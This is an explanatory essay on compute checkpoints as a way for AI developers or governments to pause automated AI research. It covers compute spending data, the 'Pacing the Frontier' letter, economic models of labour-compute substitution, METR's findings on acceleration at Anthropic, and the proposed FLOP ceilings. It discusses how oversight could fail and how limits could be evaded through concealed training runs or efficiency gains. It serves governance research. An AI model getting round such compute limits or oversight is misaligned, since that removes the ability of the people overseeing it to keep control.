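# Compute checkpoints as a way to pause automated AI research

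## What a compute checkpoint is and why it has been proposed

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now hand a growing share of their research to AI systems. These systems write code, run experiments, interpret the results and propose what to try next, and developers use their findings to build the systems that succeed them. A developer that relies on this automated AI research may reach a point where its staff can no longer follow the work, and it may want a way to stop before then. One way is a compute checkpoint, a preset point at which the developer must not use more computing power, or must not use more of it for research, until it has met stated conditions.

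Supporters of the idea want to protect oversight, meaning the ability of people at a developer to understand, check and stop what its AI systems do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model Claude writes most of the company's code while engineers direct and review it, and that human review has become a bottleneck. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. A company in that position can hold its AI systems to the pace of its reviewers or it can review less, and competition gives it a reason to review less.

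According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, automated AI research could raise risk in two ways. It could bring dangers such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare. It could also weaken oversight, which would make those dangers worse and might create new ones.

One experiment shows why people who want to be able to pause automated AI research focus on computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress as a share of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents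 closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. This is a narrow demonstration, because humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But Anthropic says that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still requires compute. If labour stops limiting research, the supply of chips is one of the few remaining limits that a company could deliberately tighten.

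### What compute is and where it goes

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI models. They can measure it in operations or in chip-hours. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic operations in total, FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them, and a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a conversion that comes down to this:

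chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s of the chip × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. At half that utilisation, the same number of operations needs twice as many chip-hours.

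A limit set in FLOP would restrict experiments less than one set in chip-hours. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A chip-hour of experiments therefore yields fewer operations than a chip-hour of a well-run training job.

An AI company uses compute in four main ways. Final training runs produce the models that the company releases. Experiments come before these runs and consist of smaller runs that test ideas, the generation of artificial training data, and the training of models that are never released. AI agents doing research also use compute, because each agent is a finished model running on the company's chips. The fourth use is external inference, which means running finished models for customers.

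These uses feed one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate inputs in a model of AI progress. Experiments and research agents yield better algorithms. Those algorithms, combined with training compute, yield more capable models, which then do better research. A shortage of any one input can hold back the whole loop if the others cannot replace it. A checkpoint could in principle act on any of these uses.

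The most detailed figures on how a leading developer divides its compute are from 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs for released models took only about a tenth of the R&D figure. By that estimate, roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending went to experiments and other development work.

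The estimate is uncertain because the totals come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final training runs itself. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Still, Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. A rule that covers only final training runs would miss most of the compute used to develop a model.

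Newer figures are available but less detailed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on that filing, serving paying customers took no more than 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44% a year earlier.

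| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Final runs as share of R&D compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | – | Epoch AI |
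| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion, including internal use | $2.38 billion | – | Tom's Hardware |

Neither of the newer breakdowns separates final runs from experiments or shows how much compute research agents use. Only forecasts give those figures. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on fast AI progress, projected that a leading company automating its research would spend 5–10% of its compute on running research agents, 20% on artificial training data and 35% on large experiments. If that is roughly right, a limit on the agents alone would affect a small part of the compute behind automated research, though possibly the part that matters most for oversight.

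### The argument in five premises

The case for a compute checkpoint needs all of the following to hold.

1. Faster AI research needs more compute. Anthropic expects that if AI systems came to build their own successors, the availability of compute would set the pace, or else the speed at which the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. That second possibility is the weak point, since it would let research accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. There is an awkwardness on the other side as well. Fist and Khan, writing for the Institute for Progress, think that compute bottlenecks might keep AI progress at its current rate even after automation. In that case a checkpoint would work well and hardly anyone would need it.

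2. Compute can be counted, and few people assign it. Chips are physical objects that draw power and cost money, and a handful of managers at each developer decide who gets them. Outsiders see much less. Epoch AI put Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range from 1 million to 2.5 million. How a company divides its total is harder still to see: Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not disclose how it decides the split. Audited disclosures are one proposed remedy.

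3. A developer can set the stopping point before oversight fails. It has to choose a signal that appears early enough, and then act on it. The Institute for Progress wants thresholds that rest on rigorous analysis, but it lists among the open questions which research activities they should cover and how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities keep growing exponentially.

4. The time bought there is useful. A pause has to let something catch up, whether that is safety research, security or the reviewers themselves. If AI systems do most of the safety research too, a limit that also starves them of compute could waste the time it buys. This is a reason to aim the limit at capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, and to leave safety work outside it.

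5. The limit will hold against rivals and cheating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders who agree that a slowdown may become necessary, while no single developer can afford to brake alone. Nor would an agreement among the leading developers cover all the hardware, since most AI compute is probably in other hands, by Epoch AI's estimate.

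Someone who accepts the first two premises but doubts the last could still want a developer to adopt a checkpoint for its own safety. The checkpoint would protect against accidents at that company but have little effect on the pace of the field.

### Three forms of checkpoint

Proposals differ in what they limit. The figures in these examples are invented.

- A fixed limit on operations: "No training run may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP until outside evaluators have approved the developer's safeguards."
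- A limit on the share of compute spent on capabilities research: "Capabilities research may use at most 40% of the company's chip-hours in any quarter."
- Staged release: "The research division receives a new data centre's chips in five tranches, each of which waits until the conditions for it are met."

A fixed limit is the simplest to state, but someone must decide whether it applies to each run or to everything the company does in a year. A limit on R&D's share of compute lets the company keep growing and serving customers, but the company must label every job. Those labels will be contestable, because the same chips and the same model can answer a customer's question in one hour and design an experiment in the next. R&D compute can also grow while its share falls. OpenAI's R&D share fell from about three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half of its compute in 2025, yet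 Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion over the same period. Staged release depends mainly on the conditions for using each new tranche of compute. A developer might first have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe.

The forms can be combined, for example by releasing compute in stages and capping the share of each stage that goes to capabilities research. In every version, the developer has to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Anthropic lists these three matters in its discussion of what would make a pause credible.

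### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The most prominent request for this kind of mechanism came in July 2026 from people who work at AI developers. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatures in one early copy, and the Institute for Progress later counted more than 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

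The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of AI capability, without necessarily halting their work. The letter does not call for an immediate pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Some coverage overstated the request, including Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, for CNN. The letter also does not mention compute. A checkpoint is one candidate for the tools the signers want, but their signatures are not evidence that they favour it over others.

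The restraint probably helped to gather support. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the effort, though OpenAI spoke of a need to pace progress "at some point in the future". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a rough count in which the signers made up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's. He approved of the letter for separating preparation from the decision to intervene. The same article carries an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Soares thought the signers had played down the danger, and he doubted that security measures or stronger oversight would help much once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest.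 If he is right, a short pause to improve oversight would achieve very little.

Two responses to the letter come closer to a checkpoint. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed it and commented that he would like AI companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The Institute for Progress proposed defining "pacing" by specifying which automated research activities carry severe risks and setting thresholds for them. When a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and talent into serving customers, new applications or safety research. This is close to a limit on shares that takes effect when a developer crosses a threshold. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

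The main doubt about all such schemes is that a limit on compute may not limit capability for long. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The other doubt is that a developer that stops at its checkpoint may let a rival take the lead by carrying on, openly or in secret. Anthropic itself warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

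## Whether AI research can accelerate without more compute

The first premise of the case for a checkpoint fails if AI systems can keep speeding up research on the chips a developer already owns. They could do so by picking better experiments, running smaller ones and writing more efficient code. Most people in this debate accept that such improvements can replace some compute, but they disagree about how much.

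### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists meet the same problem when they ask how far workers can stand in for machines. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, applies their standard formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [aL^p + (1 − a)C^p]^(1/p)

Y is research output, here the pace at which AI software improves. L is cognitive labour, the work of having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, whether done by people or AI systems. C is the compute available for experiments, and a is the weight of labour relative to compute. The number p determines how easily labour replaces compute. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which equals 1/(1 − p). When the elasticity is below 1, p is negative and the inputs are complements, so extra labour achieves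 little without extra compute; when it is above 1, p is positive and they are substitutes.

Suppose a is 0.5, C stays at 1, and L grows without limit because the developer can run ever more AI researchers. If p is negative, L^p shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/p). At p = −0.5 this limit is 4, so research could never run at more than four times today's speed on the same chips, however many AI researchers worked on it and however capable they were. The cap rises to 32 times at p = −0.2, and there is no cap at p = 0 or above.

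The table works out some intermediate cases from the same formula. Today's labour, compute and research speed all equal 1.

| p | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Cap | Compute that keeps speed at 1 with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 28% of today's |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 1% |
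| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 17 | none | impossible, even with no compute |

In the first two rows, compute is a hard bottleneck, but a hundredfold increase in labour still makes research three to six times faster on the same chips. A checkpoint that only freezes total compute would therefore cap the acceleration but not prevent it. A developer trying to hold research at today's speed would have to cut the compute for experiments as its AI workforce grew. Even in the row most favourable to a checkpoint, the developer would give up nearly three-quarters of that compute.

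The caps also depend on a, which in this formula equals labour's present share of research costs. The value 0.5 is only a convenient choice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, the caps drop from 4 and 32 to roughly 2.3 and 7.6, which would make a freeze considerably more effective.

### What developers' spending reveals

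According to Davidson, estimates of p for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI argued that compute would stop a software-driven acceleration, using an estimate for American manufacturing that implies a cap of about six. But manufacturing is a poor guide to AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI developers.

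Their method relies on prices. If a company can easily swap labour for compute, it will buy much more compute per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages. If it cannot, the ratio will hardly change. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They then fitted two versions of the formula.

The baseline version assumes that research needs raw compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes, so a fixed supply of compute does not cap research progress. The other version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the largest current models. If a company doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest models, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated elasticity in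 this version is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more of these experiments.

The two results disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the decade, wages made up a shrinking share of these companies' research spending. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, so by that measure companies shifted spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

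Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending that year shows nearly the reverse, with final training runs making up the smaller part. The fixed ratio weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also mix researchers with sales and operations staff, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

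The effect of a checkpoint depends heavily on which version is correct. If research depends on raw compute and labour easily replaces it, freezing the compute for experiments would barely slow a developer with abundant AI labour. If research depends on frontier-sized experiments, a developer could hold it back by restricting only its large experiments.

The formula treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but AI agents that do research also run on chips, which favours a checkpoint in either case. Whitfill and Wu calculate the AI workforce as the compute available for running models, multiplied by the efficiency of the software and divided by the compute each agent needs. A limit on the chips used for both agents and experiments therefore reduces both inputs, and in this formula halving both inputs cuts research output by half, whatever the value of p. Agents are also using a growing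 share of compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The software feedback loop

Better software weakens even that kind of limit, because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Those researchers can then improve the software even faster. This is the software feedback loop, in which AI progress speeds up further progress while the number of chips stays fixed.

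Whether AI research speeds up or slows down on a fixed supply of chips depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research and are never held up by a shortage of experiments. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the same chips supply twice as much research effort per month, but the next doubling takes more effort than the last. The usual measure, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and at 1 doublings arrive at a steady rate. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two months when r is 1.2 and more than two years when r is 0.8.

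In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined how much past research effort had improved algorithms and concluded that r is probably somewhat above 1. The Forethought work uses a central figure of about 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range allows for either a rapid acceleration or a quick fizzle, so the central figure is little help in predicting which will happen. Eth and Davidson also assumed that p is 0, meaning that compute is not a hard bottleneck. Davidson has since said that this assumption is probably a little too generous, and he wrote the Forethought note to defend the conclusion against the objection.

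Some of Davidson's replies are reasons to distrust estimates from other industries. Economists usually estimate p from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. Long-run estimates also tend to be closer to 0 than short-run ones, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, while AI progress brings smarter and faster ones too. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Their median answer was six times faster.

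A stronger reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. One objection is that researchers learn important things only from near-frontier experiments, and better algorithms don't allow more of those because they also raise the frontier. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes this. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the extreme view that nothing can replace a frontier-sized experiment, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, which the rapid growth of research staff in those years could have masked.

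Davidson also finds the low caps implausible in themselves. He doubts that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress by less than a factor of 10, and he is somewhat doubtful of anything below 30. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept the low cap. Finally, he argues that a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration only if it blocked every route to better AI, such as better experimental design, extrapolation from small experiments, or software that helps a finished model use tools.

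Davidson concludes that p most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that developers could increase effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for training compute and algorithms, a 100,000-fold increase would equal between four and five years of progress. Davidson calls his post a rough research note and says further research could change his mind.

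In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the loop many times, varying the initial speed-up from automation, the value of r, and the distance to the physical limits of software. In about 60% of simulations, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happened in less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years of progress did. These percentages reflect uncertainty about the inputs, which are based largely on judgement.

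If Davidson is right about p, a checkpoint that freezes the number of chips would come too late or have too little effect. For values of p between −0.2 and 0, the Forethought calculations give similar early acceleration, and compute makes a large difference only after total cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. To slow the research, a developer would have to restrict the chips that run its AI researchers before those researchers made the chips much more productive.

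### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's papers describe what might happen once AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop was already strong enough in 2026. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. It requires that

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

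The return to research plays the same role as r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI models. The historical relation between this score and training compute gives a value of about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

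The paper estimates the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies could not yet show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. According to the paper, the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%.

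Different inputs would change this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list one recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the engineers' 9% would exceed. But compute for research agents has grown very fast, so research effort may have risen faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the return, which Cunningham and colleagues say has been rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

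Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?*, thinks the shortfall is much larger and that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, that would put the present return at 1.5–3% a point, and AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points. Technical workers in another survey reported a fairly similar gain of 1.4 to 2 times. The two views therefore differ by roughly as much as the two sets of self-reports do, and self-reports are weak evidence for either view.

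Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. If two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, total efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Some gains also have limits, since code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can only become twice as fast. AI may also become much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, without gaining the research judgement needed for new methods.

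They also raise a possibility that would make a checkpoint much more effective. Many algorithmic improvements seem to help mainly in large models. In an extreme version, which they write as C = min(A, T) × T, capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A only up to the amount of training compute T. If T stayed fixed, better algorithms would raise capability until A reached T and would then add nothing. A freeze on training compute would then limit capability even if a large automated workforce kept improving algorithms. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept paying for larger models. If a checkpoint ended that growth, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work at a fixed size, which might raise the limit on capability.

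These calculations are mildly encouraging for now. As long as the loop cannot sustain itself, a compute freeze should eventually slow progress, even if AI has made research faster in the meantime. But a checkpoint based on the 2026 figures could be out of date within a few model generations.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs both Cunningham and Whitfill, spent eleven weeks looking for this acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal figures for training compute, test results for released and unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. The team also held about 15 interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models included three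 that had finished training between July and October.

The main measurement comes from METR, which compared how fast Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

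*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic had itself published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders cannot examine that evidence.

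METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested earlier in the year that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain the Mythos result. METR instead attributes most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has doubled, then without that use of AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

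METR presents the 80% as a guess. It rests partly on interviews and staff surveys, which are hard to interpret. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same amount. It also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration. New methods can raise the pace on their own. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning and of compute during answering.

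METR found that training compute did not grow faster than before, but this does not prove that research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Training compute may still have been growing. Anthropic was also using a smaller share of its compute to serve customers than a year earlier, which left a larger share for other uses, including research agents and experiments. Its total supply of chips was growing while its research accelerated. METR's comparison of growth rates cannot show how much of the acceleration would have continued if that supply had been frozen, which is what matters for a checkpoint.

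A doubling of research speed also doesn't determine the value of p. In the worked example, with compute fixed, research runs twice as fast with 4 times the labour if p is 0, and with about 6 times the labour if p is −0.5. Nobody has measured the contribution of Anthropic's AI systems precisely enough to distinguish these two cases, and the company's compute was not fixed. The doubling is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, since a company can double its pace while its inputs grow even if its feedback loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration without that growth.

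The report implies that a checkpoint that only limited the growth of training compute would probably have missed most of this acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. A checkpoint aimed only at autonomous agents would therefore also have missed much of the acceleration. To catch it, a checkpoint would have to cover the models that employees use every day.

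METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. Of everything in the assessment, this finding bears most directly on the first premise, but it is also one of the least certain. The team changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its present view. The finding is also weak evidence of what would happen if the supply of chips stopped, because METR was assessing a company that expects to get more of them.

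Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. thezvi notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public was given a conclusion it could not check. He cites an August report in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed two. The difference is small, but it shows how much can depend on a developer's wording when only the developer has the data.

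Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would produce its own analysis. His argument is partly convincing, since a public account of how to accelerate research without extra training compute would undermine checkpoints everywhere. But it does not explain why a second outside group could not examine the same evidence in confidence.

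There is still no figure for how easily labour can replace compute, which is where the argument starts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could measure this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human staff. Before deciding where to set the limit, the developer could also take the even cheaper step of asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers without adding chips would bring little extra progress, a compute checkpoint could slow research.

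## Fixed limits on computation and the effect of efficiency gains

The simplest compute checkpoint is a fixed limit on the number of operations used in one training run, measured in FLOP, or on the speed of a cluster, measured in FLOP/s. A cluster is a group of linked chips that can work on the same task. An inspector can estimate both quantities from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

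### Two proposed ceilings

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives an example of a "gate closure" in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Under it, nobody could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The US government would begin by asking every company based in the US, doing business there or using American-made chips to stop new training runs that might exceed the training limit. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Tightly linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would later oversee the limits.

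Aguirre intends the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running models, but a cluster of that speed could also train one. It would reach the training limit in

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. This assumes that the cluster really performs 10²⁰ operations every second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips have that peak speed between them, and at 25% utilisation they would need about 463 days. A limit on speed therefore buys time. A developer that respects it cannot finish a prohibited run quickly, and inspectors have months in which to notice.

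Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ceiling a thousand times lower. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI smarter than people at every cognitive task, until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty, which the US and China would lead, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model after its initial run, but the draft also counts any new training of models that existed before the treaty.

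Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report their code and data in advance and use only methods from an approved list. The article also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, although the commentary on it describes reporting without approval. Smaller runs would need neither reporting nor approval.

The draft would also require anyone with a cluster faster than 16 H100s to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could train small models, but training a banned one would be impractical.

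Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their ceiling is slightly below the compute used to train leading models of August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose it partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, the largest permitted run would cost about $2 million under the draft and about $2 billion under Aguirre's limit.

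### How better algorithms loosen a ceiling

Both proposals count physical operations, but effective compute also rises with the efficiency of the algorithms. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, the physical compute that a given capability requires falls from C₀ today to

C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. Suppose a government sets its ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP because it fears what a slightly larger run would produce. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can build the same model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninth of the limit. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough. A developer that then uses the whole allowance gets as much as 9 or 36 times the compute would have given it when the government set the ceiling.

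| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed in two years for a capability that needs 10²⁷ today | Years until that capability needs only 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.7 |

A fixed ceiling would still slow progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency triples over the same year, effective compute grows 15-fold, or nearly four doublings. Freezing physical compute would leave about 1.6 doublings a year. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the freeze cuts growth from 4.9 doublings to 2.6. These figures assume that the ceiling does not affect the search for better algorithms, but that search also needs compute.

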